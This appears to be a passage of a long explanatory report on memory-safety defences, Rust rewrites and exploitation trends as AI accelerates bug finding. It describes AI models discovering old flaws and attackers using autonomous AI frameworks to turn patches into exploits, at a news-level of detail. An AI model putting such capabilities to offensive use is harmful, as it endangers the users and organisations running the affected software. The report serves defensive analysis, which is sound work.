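The decay of old flaws explains only part of Android's improvement. If the team had added no memory flaws after 2019, an average lifetime of 2.5 years would predict an 86% fall in the flaws found by 2024. The projected fall was 84%, even though the team was still writing plenty of C++. Programmers were probably making fewer errors per line of C++ or finding them before release.

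### When AI searches old code

The formula assumes that an old flaw is as easy to find as a new one, but RAND's study of privately held zero-days suggests otherwise. Under that assumption, a flaw that an attacker already knew about would last another 2.5 years on average before somebody else found it, but RAND measured 6.9 years. RAND studied different software over a different period, but the gap suggests that skilled attackers hold flaws that are harder to find than most. If so, an average lifetime is a poor guide to the flaws that matter most.

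AI has found more evidence of this. If flaws had an average lifetime of 2.5 years, only about one in 600 would survive for 16 years, like the one in FFmpeg, and one in 49,000 for 27 years, like the one in OpenBSD. A few flaws that old would be weak evidence, because so many flaws exist, but Carlini and colleagues say that many of Mythos Preview's finds were ten or twenty years old. Fuzzers and human reviewers had probably removed the flaws they were good at finding, and few of the rest were found until AI began searching.

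For that remainder, AI should make the decay much faster. Whether this makes users safer depends on who searches first and how quickly developers can write patches. In the table, a program whose flaws last 2.5 years on average has 330 to fix in the first year. If they last six months on average, it has 865. If the developers can fix only 400 a year, the other 465 are still in the program, and attackers with similar tools can find them too.

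Something similar happened at Microsoft, according to a ProPublica investigation reprinted on Techdirt's *bug hunting* page and based partly on a recording of a company meeting in May 2026. Mythos Preview had found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in SharePoint, Microsoft's collaboration software, in April alone. A manager told engineers that the model was finding bugs faster than the company could patch them. The account doesn't give the bugs' ages or say how many were memory errors, so it is better evidence about the pressure on patching than about the decay of old C++ code.

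The flaws that AI finds may also be worse than average. Google found that AI-discovered vulnerabilities are more likely than others to allow remote code execution (Kovacs, 2026), though that may reflect what people ask AI to look for. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors partly because critical software is written in C and C++ and automatic tools can confirm such errors almost perfectly. Attackers and defenders therefore both get results from AI searches first in old C and C++ code.

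All this weakens the advice to leave old code alone. That advice is sound if the remaining flaws are so hard to find that nobody will use them, but AI makes this a risky assumption for code that handles files or messages from strangers. Such code may now be worth rewriting, especially since AI can do part of the work. Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* describes one such conversion, of an image library from C to Rust. Another option is to prove that the existing code is secure. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), by Anthropic and its partner Theorem, describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. This used to take experts years for a single project. A proof can rule out flaws without a change of language, but it covers only the properties somebody chose to state.

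Google has not published a memory-safety share for 2026, which would be the first real test of the decay argument since AI began searching old code on a large scale. Android's security bulletins show only that the number of fixes varies widely from month to month. *Android's October 2026 Updates Patch 25 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports 25 fixes in October, while *Google Issues Patches for Critical Android Flaw That Could Allow RCE* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports 216 in November, 23 of them rated critical. The November total is higher than the roughly 150 vulnerabilities that Google's figures imply for all of 2024, although the bulletins may cover components that those figures leave out.

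In December, Google fixed 85 flaws in Android, two of which could let an attacker run code remotely without any action by the user, according to The Hacker News' *Google Fixes Android Video Decoder and IMS Flaws That Could Allow RCE* (2026). Both involved memory corruption, as RodHat's *Android 17 QPR2* (2026) explains. One was in the decoder for MPEG-2, a video format from the 1990s, and the other was in software that phone networks use for voice calls. Google knew of no attacks using them. Memory errors may therefore account for some of Android's most dangerous flaws even if they are rare.

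If more memory flaws are found in Android in 2026, AI could be exposing errors from 2010 while the code written in 2026 contains almost none. The rise alone wouldn't show that Rust had failed. Google could make the cause clear by publishing the age and language of the code behind each flaw.

### Flaws in memory-safe code

About 4% of Android's Rust code is marked "unsafe", which permits five additional operations, such as following a raw memory address, but leaves the language's other checks on. Android's data suggests that this code is much less error-prone than C, although critics have said it could be as bad or worse. At C's rate of 1,000 memory flaws per million lines, the roughly 200,000 lines of unsafe Rust would contain about 200, and Google knows of one. Vander Stoep isn't sure why the code is so much better, but suggests that developers keep unsafe passages small and self-contained,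 and that reviewers examine them more closely.

Labelling unsafe operations shows anyone searching for flaws, including attackers, where to look. Mythos Preview found an error in one of these operations in a virtual machine monitor. The error would let a malicious cloud customer write to the memory of the host, the program that runs the virtual machines.

Carlini and colleagues say this flaw makes it easy to crash the host and might serve as one part of an exploit chain. They haven't named the product or described its protections, so readers can't tell whether the model failed to build a working exploit because of mitigations, a weak primitive or its own limits as an early model. A stronger model might succeed. For now, the case shows that a memory-safe language doesn't guarantee isolation between customers, and that a remaining flaw doesn't necessarily lead to a working exploit.

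Nearly all Rust programs also depend on Rust's standard library, which offers safe functions built on unsafe code. *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, 2026) reports that Microsoft's FORGE Lab used an AI-powered scanner to find several memory errors in the library's two main components, `core` and `std`. Some of these errors allow a program with no unsafe code of its own to break Rust's rules and corrupt memory.

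Bae traces the errors to three mistaken assumptions. In some cases, programmers writing unsafe code assumed that another function would not panic, Rust's term for abandoning an operation after an error. A panic at the wrong moment can leave data half-updated. In other cases, they assumed that functions supplied by the library's users would behave correctly, for instance by reporting an accurate length. In the rest, they assumed too much about the operating system. Rust specialists already knew the first two patterns and still find them difficult to avoid. Bae thinks errors at the boundary with the operating system have only now become feasible to find.

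These errors are in code that other programs build on, so they could affect a great many programs. But a program is at risk only if it uses the faulty function in the way that triggers the error, and the published findings don't show how many do. Bae concludes that Rust's standard is hard to meet but worth keeping.

The findings suggest that the number of known Rust flaws depends on how hard people look. Georgia Tech's *New Bugs Identified in Popular Programming Language* reports that a tool called Rudra had earlier doubled the number of known memory-safety bugs in Rust in six and a half hours. Android's figure of 0.2 per million lines could also rise if Google or an attacker searched the code as thoroughly with AI, though it would have to rise a great deal to approach the figure for C++. In November 2024, the Rust Foundation and Amazon's cloud division launched a contest to verify Rust's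 standard library by proof instead of searching for bugs. Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* describes the contest's progress.

The compiler that enforces Rust's rules also has flaws. Claude found that for more than seven years it had accepted a five-line program that reads memory after freeing it, despite containing no unsafe code. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the model found several dozen bugs of this type and that Rust's maintainers have about 178 similar ones open. In October, somebody reported one that dates back 11 years.

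*What the 11-year-old Rust borrow checker bug means* (Owen, 2026) reports the Rust project's view that exploiting the flaw takes deliberately malicious code. The flaw mainly endangers organisations that accept code from strangers and assume that code without an "unsafe" label can't corrupt memory. A malicious contributor could hide a memory error in a harmless-looking change. This gives attackers far fewer opportunities than ordinary C++, where an honest mistake is enough to create a memory error.

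Rust also can't protect a program from its remaining C and C++ code. The Rust and C/C++ code usually share memory, so an overflow in an old C++ library can overwrite data belonging to the new Rust code. A product that is 90% Rust may therefore be only as safe as the other 10%, unless a sandbox separates the two.

### Logic errors

A program can handle memory correctly and still contain logic errors. Kobzol gives the example of a programmer who forgets to restrict an administration page to administrators, which can happen in any language. Logic errors will make up a growing share of vulnerabilities as memory errors disappear, and Android's figures suggest that their number has already grown.

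Logic errors also need much less exploit development than memory errors, and the difficult part is finding them. An attacker who finds a missing permission check can often just open the page, without learning any addresses or getting past a canary. Calif's exploit for the Screen Sharing flaw in macOS took about four hours. AI therefore saves an attacker less work on exploiting a logic error than on a memory error.

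AI is also becoming good at finding logic bugs. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines a logic bug as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules a program should follow. The researchers tested four search methods on 21 past bugs, giving Claude Mythos 5 the unpatched source code but not the fix. Eight of the bugs came from image-png, a library written in Rust.

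*Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that when the model had to work out for itself which rule each program should obey, reading and testing the code found 11 of the 21 bugs. Trying to prove the code correct in ordinary reasoning found eight, and two more automated methods, including fuzzing with the model's help, found none. When the researchers told the model the rules, the two successful methods found 20 and 21. Much of the difficulty evidently lies in knowing what a program is supposed to do. Developers know this better than outsiders, so they could gain an advantage over attackers by writing the rules down.

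Newer models need less of that help. Without the rules, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the bugs, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of the bugs had been public for years, so the models may have remembered a few. But the researchers also found new ones, including a flaw in macOS that lets an attacker gain extra privileges and another in Caliptra, an open-source security component for chips, that could have let a compromised part run unverified firmware.

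They found more than 100 further errors in the part of the Linux kernel that checks small programs, known as eBPF programs, before they run inside the kernel. The checker is meant to reject programs that would misuse memory, so a mistake in its logic can let memory corruption back in. The errors in Rust's compiler work the same way, because both defences depend on the logic of the software that enforces memory safety.

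Developers can prevent some whole classes of logic errors, but not by choosing a memory-safe language. Google says it has had remarkable success with cross-site scripting, in which a website runs an attacker's script in another user's browser. It built the rule against this into the libraries and tools its programmers use, so that vulnerable code is hard to write. This works for rules that thousands of programs share, but a rule about who may approve one company's invoices exists in only one program, so its developers have to state and check it themselves.

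## How fast defenders can deploy protections

A protection does nothing until it is running on the machine under attack. In the ExploitGym tests, the estimated cost of exploiting a protected target fell by four fifths between two OpenAI models dated seven weeks apart. Defenders can switch on some protections in about the same time, but others need new processors and take years to reach most users.

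### Memory tagging: six years to ship

Arm defines the architecture, or common set of instructions, that the processors in nearly all phones follow. Its memory tagging took six years to go from a specification to default use in a mainstream product.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Arm publishes the specification |
| 2022 | Arm publishes a stricter version, developed with Apple |
| October 2023 | Google's Pixel 8 is the first phone to support tagging, but leaves it off by default |
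| September 2025 | Apple turns tagging on by default in the iPhone 17 and iPhone Air |
| October 2025 | Apple's M5 processor brings tagging to Macs |

Designing a processor takes years, and Arm intended the first version of memory tagging mainly for finding bugs. Apple thought it was too weak to stop attackers, so the two companies revised it. Tagging also turns hidden memory errors into crashes, so a phone maker has reason to test its software thoroughly before turning tagging on for everyone.

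Users then have to buy the new devices. If every new device has tagging, and owners replace devices at a constant rate whatever their age, the share of devices with tagging after *t* years is

*share covered = 1 − e^(−t/L)*

where *L* is the average time a device stays in use. The lifetimes in the table are assumptions.

| Average time in use | Half covered after | 90% covered after |
|---|---|---|
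| 4 years (a phone) | 2.8 years | 9.2 years |
| 6 years (a laptop) | 4.2 years | 13.8 years |
| 15 years (a car or factory machine) | 10.4 years | 34.5 years |

On these assumptions, half of all iPhones would have tagging by mid-2028, nine years after Arm's specification, and 90% by late 2034. The 2034 date is probably too late, because people tend to replace their oldest phones first. If everyone replaced their phone after exactly four years, coverage would be complete by autumn 2029. However, Apple kept selling older models without tagging after September 2025, which delays both dates. Other phone makers still have to choose a chip with tagging, pay for it and turn it on.

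How quickly the average phone gets protection matters less to the people most at risk from spyware, such as journalists, because they can buy a protected phone today. But properly fixing a hardware weakness, like the one that lets attackers learn memory tags on Pixel phones, may require a new processor, and users would then have to wait again for phones that include it.

Dan Wallach manages a programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency, that aims to translate old C code into Rust. In *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all*, Wallach (2026) reviewed hardware defences, including tagging, and asked what to do about all the world's legacy computers. Part of the answer is to use protections that run on existing processors.

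### Bounds checks that need only a rebuild

Many C++ programs keep their data in containers from the standard library, such as the vector, a list that can grow. If a program tries to read item 100 of a 64-item vector, the traditional library returns whatever is at that location in memory. A hardened library first checks whether the item number is in range and stops the program if it isn't. Developers can add these checks by setting a compiler option and rebuilding, usually without changing their own code.

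Since 2022, Chrome has used a hardened C++ standard library, which adds safety checks that run with the program. In November 2024 Google reported that it had turned these checks on across its servers, which run hundreds of millions of lines of C++. The checks slowed programs by an average of 0.3%, uncovered more than 1,000 bugs, and cut the rate of one common type of memory crash by 30%. Google expected them to prevent another 1,000 to 2,000 bugs a year. The next version of the language standard, C++26, includes a hardened library, so other developers should find the checks easier to adopt.

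These checks protect only data stored in the library's containers. They would catch the overlong name from the earlier example if the program kept it in a vector and copied it in through a checked operation, but not if it used a plain array and a pointer. They generally don't catch use-after-free errors, and they don't protect FFmpeg or the Linux kernel, because both are mostly written in C and don't use the C++ library.

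Developers can extend the coverage by replacing plain arrays with containers, and AI is well suited to this kind of repetitive editing. *Google used Gemini 4 Argon to eliminate an entire category of Chrome* (Cubbins, 2026) describes how Google had its model rework six million lines of old Chromium code to eliminate one category of crash. A few years ago, a change on that scale would have taken a team a long time.

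### How Google rewrote giflib

The more thorough option for C code is to translate it into Rust, as Google did with giflib, a widely used GIF library of about 3,000 lines. Wallach considers hand-written code for reading complex formats a top priority because it is arguably the source of 80% of catalogued vulnerabilities in C and C++ software.

何 (2026) reports in *谷歌Gemini AI助C程式碼移植Rust 意外揪出零日漏洞* that two Google engineers, Bastian Kersting and Max Hils, gave the C code to the company's Gemini model and asked for equivalent Rust. They kept the names other programs use to call the library, so those programs could use the new version. People had to correct the first draft, mostly where Rust and C code exchange pointers, because the Rust code has to account for which side owns a piece of memory and how long it stays valid. 何 doesn't say how many hours this took.

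The engineers then ran both versions on the same inputs to check that they behaved identically, a method called differential testing. Gemini fixed the differences they found. Both versions decoded more than 30 million real GIF files, and the images had to match bit for bit. Real files rarely contain the malformed data an attacker would use, so the team also ran a fuzzer for six days and 200 million rounds.

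The fuzzer found two bugs in the original C code. The decompression code handled a rare case wrongly, and an earlier patch had introduced an out-of-bounds write. Outside researchers later reported the out-of-bounds write publicly, but by then Google's servers were running the Rust version, which didn't have it.

The Rust version is about as fast as the C one. Google also removed the sandboxes it had used to isolate image decoding, which shortened the longest delays. An attacker who finds a memory error in the new library therefore no longer needs a second flaw to escape a sandbox. Such an error is still possible because the compiler can't fully check the code where Rust meets C. Removing the sandboxes looks reasonable for 3,000 heavily tested lines, but would be riskier for a large library with few tests.

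Other users of giflib still had the C version. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-26740 giflib* (2026) shows that Fedora Linux received the report on 18 March and closed it with a fix on 30 May, 73 days later. Debian's *CVE-2026-26740* lists three Debian releases as vulnerable and only the newer development versions as fixed. The flaw may not have seemed urgent, because Debian's entry lists denial of service as its only effect. Google has published its Rust version for anyone to use, but each distributor has to decide whether to trust it and then replace the C library.

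### Larger rewrites

Much bigger programs have followed. Bun, a tool for running JavaScript outside a browser, was written in Zig, a language that leaves memory management largely to the programmer. Botmonster Tech's *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (2026) reports that AI agents moved Bun's 535,000 lines to Rust in 11 days. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, had taken a year to write the far smaller first version. In the project's own account, Bun (2026), he discloses that Anthropic owns Bun and that a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 did much of the rewrite.

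According to iMagazine's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's agents are now rewriting the Zircon operating system kernel in Rust. Chromium's developers are more cautious with their image decoders. Antipov's *C++ отправляют на заслуженный отдых* (2026) reports that they have built a common framework for replacing the decoders gradually.

These projects make older cost estimates look obsolete. Wallach cites an industry estimate of $1 trillion to rewrite a billion lines of code, or $1,000 a line. At that rate, rewriting giflib would have cost $3 million and rewriting Bun $535 million. The giflib figure alone would pay for more than 11 years of an expert's time at the $5,000 a week assumed earlier. The estimate presumably includes testing and release as well as writing the code, and testing and release costs haven't fallen nearly as much.

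A rewrite can also introduce new mistakes. Ubuntu has replaced some basic Linux commands, such as those for copying and deleting files, with Rust versions. Botmonster Tech counts 44 security advisories for the new versions, none of them for memory errors. Developers had fixed most of the logic errors in the old C commands over decades of use, and the new code had to go through the same process. This strengthens the case for leaving old code alone where an attacker couldn't easily reach its memory errors.

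### Can machines translate all C code?

DARPA wants to make such translations routine through its TRACTOR programme. DARPA's *Translating All C to Rust* sets the goal of matching the quality and style of a skilled Rust programmer. Wallach proposed the idea in December 2022, DARPA announced the programme in July 2024, and six teams began work in June 2025. In those two and a half years, general-purpose AI models became able to do much of the translation.

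An older tool called c2rust translates C into Rust mechanically, but it marks the code as "unsafe" and reproduces the original's pointer operations, including any errors. Wallach shows it turning a three-line C program into about 30 lines of Rust that still crash in the same situation. Such a translation adds almost no protection, so the share of unsafe code remaining matters as much as whether the program runs.

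Published success rates for translating C to Rust have risen quickly. *Translating C to Rust* (Larson, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o1 solved 15% of CRUST-Bench, a set of 100 C projects with hand-written tests, on the first try and 37% when it could repair its mistakes. *ORBIT* (April 2026), which describes a system that coordinates several AI agents, reports that all the system's translations compiled, with a test success rate of 91.7% and much better memory safety than c2rust.

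The two figures may not measure the same thing. If 91.7% is the share of individual tests passed, many projects could still have at least one failure. With ten independent tests per project, for example, only 42% of projects would pass them all. Developers may be able to fix the remaining failures fairly cheaply. *Translating Large-Scale C Repositories to Idiomatic Rust* (2025) found that when its system's output failed some tests, developers finished the translation in an average of 4.5 hours, which costs about $560 at the assumed expert rate. The system's translations also contained less unsafe code than those of six earlier systems.

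Bai and Palit (2025), in *RustAssure*, warn that AI translations from C to Rust often contain subtle bugs that ordinary tests and fuzzing can miss. They therefore compare the two versions symbolically, which means reasoning about whole ranges of inputs instead of trying them one at a time. Farrukh, Coskun and colleagues (2026), in *SafeTrans*, tested six models on 2,653 C programs. Repeated repair raised the success rate of the best model, GPT-4o, from 54% to 80%, but some classes of vulnerability survived in the Rust. GPT-4o is now old, so the 80% is weak evidence of what current systems can do. The surviving vulnerabilities are a more lasting concern, because if the C code lacks a permission check, a faithful translation will lack it too.

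It isn't always clear what a correct translation from C to Rust would be. Wallach gave Gemini a small C program in which an overlong password could overwrite the value that records whether the login succeeded. Gemini's Rust version removed the flaw, but it also exited quietly when the user supplied no password, where the original would probably have crashed. The new behaviour is better, but it means the two programs are not strictly equivalent. In a large program without a specification, other software may depend on behaviour that looks like a mistake.

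This may be why TRACTOR teams put so much work into checking their translations. Galois' *CRISP & CLEAR* describes one tool that translates the code and another that formally verifies whether the result behaves like the original. *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026) describes the Intel team's work on equivalence testing at scale. Wallach considers evidence of equivalence harder to produce than the translation itself, because a team has to be convinced before it will abandon working C code.

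### Checking code that is already in use

AI is also making some of this checking faster. Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026) describes how a model set up a fuzzing campaign, a job that used to require a specialist, for the very common compression library zlib. The model had strict rules about what counted as a real bug. It set aside one early crash because no realistic program could trigger it, then found more serious problems without human help. Trail of Bits thinks that without such rules a model would produce a huge number of false reports.

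Even a good comparison can mislead if the tested code differs from the code people run. Runtime Verification, a formal methods company, compared a piece of the Linux kernel with a Rust rewrite and found that the two calculated the size of a buffer differently. This was partly because the engineers had compiled the C code without an option that the kernel's developers use, so the compiler optimised it differently. After the engineers added that option and fixed a translation error, the two versions agreed on all 54,019 test inputs. Google's giflib fuzzer ran several thousand times as many rounds, though the kernel test still reached 93% of the code paths it measured.

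Formal proofs of existing code have an unusual speed advantage because a successful proof already applies to everyone running that exact version, and nobody has to install anything. Claude's proofs for 123 open-source libraries cover the compiled code, which avoids the compiler problem. If a proof fails because of a real flaw, developers still have to write and ship a patch. Each proof applies to only one version, so somebody has to repeat or adapt it whenever the code changes.

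### The steps AI speeds up least

Writing and testing are only part of deployment. In an invented example, a supplier of hospital equipment needs 12 months to rewrite its software in a safer language, 6 to test it, 6 to get it certified and 12 to install it at every hospital. If AI makes the rewriting 20 times faster and halves the testing time, the total falls from 36 months to just under 22. An attacker with the same 20-fold speedup can write an exploit in two working days instead of eight weeks and use it immediately.

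Certification may speed up a little as the tools mature. Wallach notes that several companies already sell versions of Rust that meet the car industry's main safety standard, and that versions for aircraft, trains and spacecraft are planned. This removes one obstacle, but a car maker still has to show that its own software is safe. Regulators may also ask for more evidence when an AI has written the code.

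Safer code can also fail in ways that some products can't tolerate. A Rust program or a hardened C++ library typically stops when it detects a state that should be impossible, which is better than letting an attacker take over. Wallach mentions that a Rust program that stopped this way caused an outage at the internet company Cloudflare in November 2025. A web server can restart within seconds, but the controller of a moving train can't simply stop, so engineers have to design and test what happens next.

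Deployment time depends mostly on who controls the machines. Google can replace a library on its own servers once it is satisfied with the tests. A browser maker can send a rebuilt program to most users through automatic updates, while a Linux distributor has to consider every other program that uses the library. For open-source libraries, a lack of money is often the first obstacle. In *The Great Refactor*, Bradley and Sastry propose using AI to rewrite widely used libraries whose maintainers lack resources. One such rewrite could protect thousands of products if their makers adopt it.

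### Devices that get no protection

Many devices will never receive these protections. Home routers, cameras and industrial controllers often stay in use long after their makers stop issuing updates, and some makers have gone out of business. If owners keep a type of device for ten years and its maker supports it for five, half of the devices in use are unsupported at any time, however quickly AI writes patches. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is due to require at least five years of security updates for most connected products from December 2027, but it won't restore support for most devices sold before then.

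Even a manufacturer that still issues updates may be able to add few protections. Many of the cheapest chips lack the hardware that address randomisation relies on, and devices may have no spare memory for extra checks. Nobody can add memory tagging to an existing processor. Translating the software into a memory-safe language is possible if the source code still exists and the device accepts updates, but somebody has to pay for testing on hardware that no longer brings in revenue.

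Attackers can also use an exploit for abandoned devices openly for as long as the devices remain connected, because no patch will ever block it. They can turn each new AI model on the same unchanged software, often with the help of flaws that others have already published. Owners can disconnect such a device, put it behind a firewall that somebody still maintains, or replace it. AI does little to make any of these options easier or less expensive, and many owners don't know that support has ended.

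## What attacks in the field show

Records of real attacks show more exploitation in 2026 than in 2025, but it rose much less than the number of known flaws. The clearest cases of attackers building exploits with AI mostly involve web applications, where protections against memory corruption rarely apply.

### Twice as many known flaws

The public CVE catalogue gives each known software flaw a number. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, had counted 100,222 new entries for the year by 13 November. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. A VulnCheck specialist attributed most of the growth to people using AI to search for flaws. VulnCheck said the share of flaws that attackers exploit had stayed at about 1.4%.

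If the total number of flaws doubled and the share exploited stayed the same, twice as many would be exploited. At 1.4%, that would be about 670 flaws from the 2025 total and about 1,400 from the 2026 total.

VulnCheck's own counts don't show that doubling, at least up to the end of June. Its *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) lists 495 flaws with new evidence of exploitation in the first half of the year, 10% more than in the previous six months. CVE entries grew by 45% over the same period, so the ratio of exploited flaws to entries fell to 1.4%, compared with 1.8% (884 flaws) for all of 2025. For the count to reach 1,400 by mid-November, the daily rate after June would have had to be nearly two and a half times the rate before it.

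Zero Day Clock, a site that combines several lists of exploited flaws, including VulnCheck's, shows no such jump. It had 674 listings for the first eight months of 2026, or about 84 a month, while VulnCheck's list alone had averaged 83 a month up to June. The site deliberately does not report exploited flaws as a share of CVE entries. The CVE catalogue is growing partly because more organisations can now issue CVE numbers. The two counts also cover different flaws, since three in ten of VulnCheck's 495 had been public for more than a year.

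Google's count is narrower, covering only flaws that became public and were attacked within the same period. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reported 141 such flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, according to The Record, a security news site.

| Count | 2025 | 2026 | Change in monthly rate |
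|---|---|---|---|
| New CVE entries (CVE.ICU) | 48,150 | 97,664 by 14 November | +133% |
| Flaws with new evidence of exploitation (VulnCheck) | 884 | 495 by 30 June | +12% |
| Flaws disclosed and exploited in the same period (Google) | 127 | 141 by 31 August | +67% |

Google's figures include July and August, when disclosures passed 10,000 a month, which may partly explain why they differ from VulnCheck's. Neither count has grown as fast as new CVE entries. Chauvin expected AI to narrow the gap between severe flaws and exploited ones. VulnCheck's figures show little sign of this up to June, but Google's show some.

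Attackers are also exploiting more zero-days. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August, up from 11 per month earlier in the year and eight per month in 2025. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) puts the 2025 total at 90 and the record, set in 2023, at 100. If 11 was the average from January to July, attackers had used about 99 by the end of August. But one busy month is weak evidence of a trend, because a single campaign can use several zero-days.

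Google attributed the year's increase to attackers quickly exploiting serious flaws, not to a large number of new zero-days. Its counts suggest that zero-days and other exploited flaws grew at about the same rate. If the counts are all based on the same definitions, zero-days made up about 70% of exploited flaws in both years.

Flaws found with AI don't yet look more likely to be attacked than others. VulnCheck identified 1,061 of them and found evidence of exploitation for 14, or 1.3%. With so few cases, the true rate could be between about 0.7% and 2.2%. Many of these flaws were also new, so attackers had had little time to use them. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that half of AI-discovered flaws can lead to remote code execution, and that severity gives some reason to expect more attacks.

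### A time-to-exploit below zero

Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, tracks how long after a patch's release attackers exploit the flaw. In *Demystifying AI Exploits*, Czarniak (2026) gives the latest mean as minus seven days and takes this to mean that attackers often exploit a flaw a week before a patch exists.

The mean can be negative because a zero-day counts as a negative number of days. Suppose attackers exploit seven flaws five days after the patch and three flaws 35 days before it. The mean is minus seven days, although attackers exploited most of the flaws only after the patch and the median is plus five.

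A few extreme cases can also shift the mean a lot. If investigators discover that attackers had used one flaw for two years before its patch, the mean for 100 flaws falls by more than seven days. Better investigation could therefore lower the mean even if attackers hadn't become any faster.

VulnCheck's data, which measure from a flaw's publication in the CVE catalogue, are less alarming. Attackers had used 29% of exploited flaws by the day of publication in 2025, and 23% in the first half of 2026. But over the same period, the median time from publication to evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days to 80.

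| First evidence of exploitation | Flaws, first half of 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| By the day of publication | 116 | 23% |
| 1–31 days after | 75 | 15% |
| 32–365 days after | 156 | 32% |
| More than a year after | 148 | 30% |

Other data suggest much faster attacks. Pogorelec (2026) reports figures from the security company Rapid7 for the third quarter of 2026 in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*. Differences between the samples probably explain much of the gap. VulnCheck's list includes many obscure flaws and old ones that attackers have only just started exploiting, and a list of the flaws that matter most to large companies would look quite different.

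The exploits in the second row of the table should be the first to increase with AI, reversing the fall that Microsoft measured between 2010 and 2013. No increase was visible by June. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, about as many as in 2024 (196) and 2025 (194).

In the first row, attackers often strike before an update exists, so faster patching would help little. Mitigations and sandboxes matter most there. In the last row, many victims never installed a patch that had been available for a year or more. According to VulnCheck, CISA now advises patching especially dangerous flaws within as little as three days.

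### What attackers do with AI

In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described exploit_agent, an attackers' framework designed to turn new patches for popular web applications into exploits and launch them without human involvement. Google believes the framework carried out the first cyberattack that AI ran from start to finish. Two months earlier, Google had said it had seen no fully autonomous attacks of this kind (Riley, 2026, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*).

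Google found the framework on a server that its operators had left exposed to the internet. The server also held data stolen from victims, and other traces pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. This is good evidence that the operators attacked real targets, but weaker evidence of how well the framework worked, because other attack tools on the server could account for some of the stolen data. Markovic (2026) reports in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* that a comment in the configuration file described the framework as a pilot.

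Other attackers have adopted AI tools made for security testing. Markovic reports an FBI warning that attackers had used one of them, ARTEX, since at least August against organisations in finance, government, defence, healthcare and energy. Google says such tools "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make them easier to catch. Getting caught matters less to an attacker with an n-day than to one who could lose a valuable zero-day as a result.

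The largest known case of harm involves PaperCut, whose software manages printers for organisations. Attackers exploited two flaws in the software as zero-days in late August. Once the flaws became public, security researchers used language models to write working exploits within a day. Four days after disclosure, a campaign that apparently used AI-built exploits hit hundreds of organisations, and at one of them the attackers gained control of the internal network within minutes. AI shortened the time customers had to install the fix, but Riley doesn't suggest that it found the flaws.

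Attackers who use AI sometimes still do the damaging part themselves. Unit 42, the research team at security company Palo Alto Networks, studied a campaign in which a Chinese-speaking attacker let an AI agent search for targets and start attacks by itself. But the confirmed damage came from exploitation the attacker did by hand.

TechNadu's *Google Detects First Potentially AI-Generated Zero-Day Exploit* explains that the first zero-day exploit Google thought criminals had built with AI bypassed two-factor login in a web-based administration tool. It worked because the tool's developer had made a wrong assumption about what could be trusted. Canaries and memory tags wouldn't have stopped the exploit, because it didn't corrupt memory.

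### The PHP emergency

PHP is a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026, its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reports that security researchers had reported the flaws after audits with OpenAI and Google models. AI therefore seems to have helped defenders first, but word of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would write exploits before website owners could update.

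TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites as a precaution. The prospect of fast exploits thus disrupted large websites without attackers having to break in.

Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days of the patch. Otto reports that most didn't work and that AI had probably written them. By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

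The decoys show that at least one exploit worked. Quick patching, the access limits and the difficulty of writing a reliable exploit could each explain why mass attacks hadn't followed, but five days is too short to tell. The PaperCut campaign began four days after disclosure, so five days without mass attacks was at least a modest success.

Defenders have to test fake exploits before deciding what to block. Testing 300 of them for half an hour each would take one person almost four weeks. The problem goes beyond PHP. Peterson (2026) reports in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* that VulnCheck had reviewed more than 17,800 public exploits and write-ups by mid-August, a pace about 40% above 2025's. The most common reason VulnCheck's researchers rejected an entry on the code-sharing site GitHub was that it contained no exploit code. The number of published exploits is therefore a poor measure of the number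 that attackers can use. Attackers who copy other people's code presumably waste time on the fakes too.

A smaller case in November shows how little time the owners of less prominent software may have before attacks begin. The OpenEMR project claims that some 100,000 medical providers use its free medical-records system. VulnCheck published a batch of flaws in the system on 8 November and set up decoy servers in seven countries. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that the first attacks arrived the next day. Over 23 days, the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks on eight flaws, from only 12 internet addresses.

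A handful of attackers could have caused all of this traffic, and attacks on decoys don't show that anyone stole patients' records. But a clinic that updates its software once a month would have been exposed for most of that time. More than 100 OpenEMR flaws became public that month, and attackers tried to exploit only six of them on the decoys.

### More fixes and a longer queue

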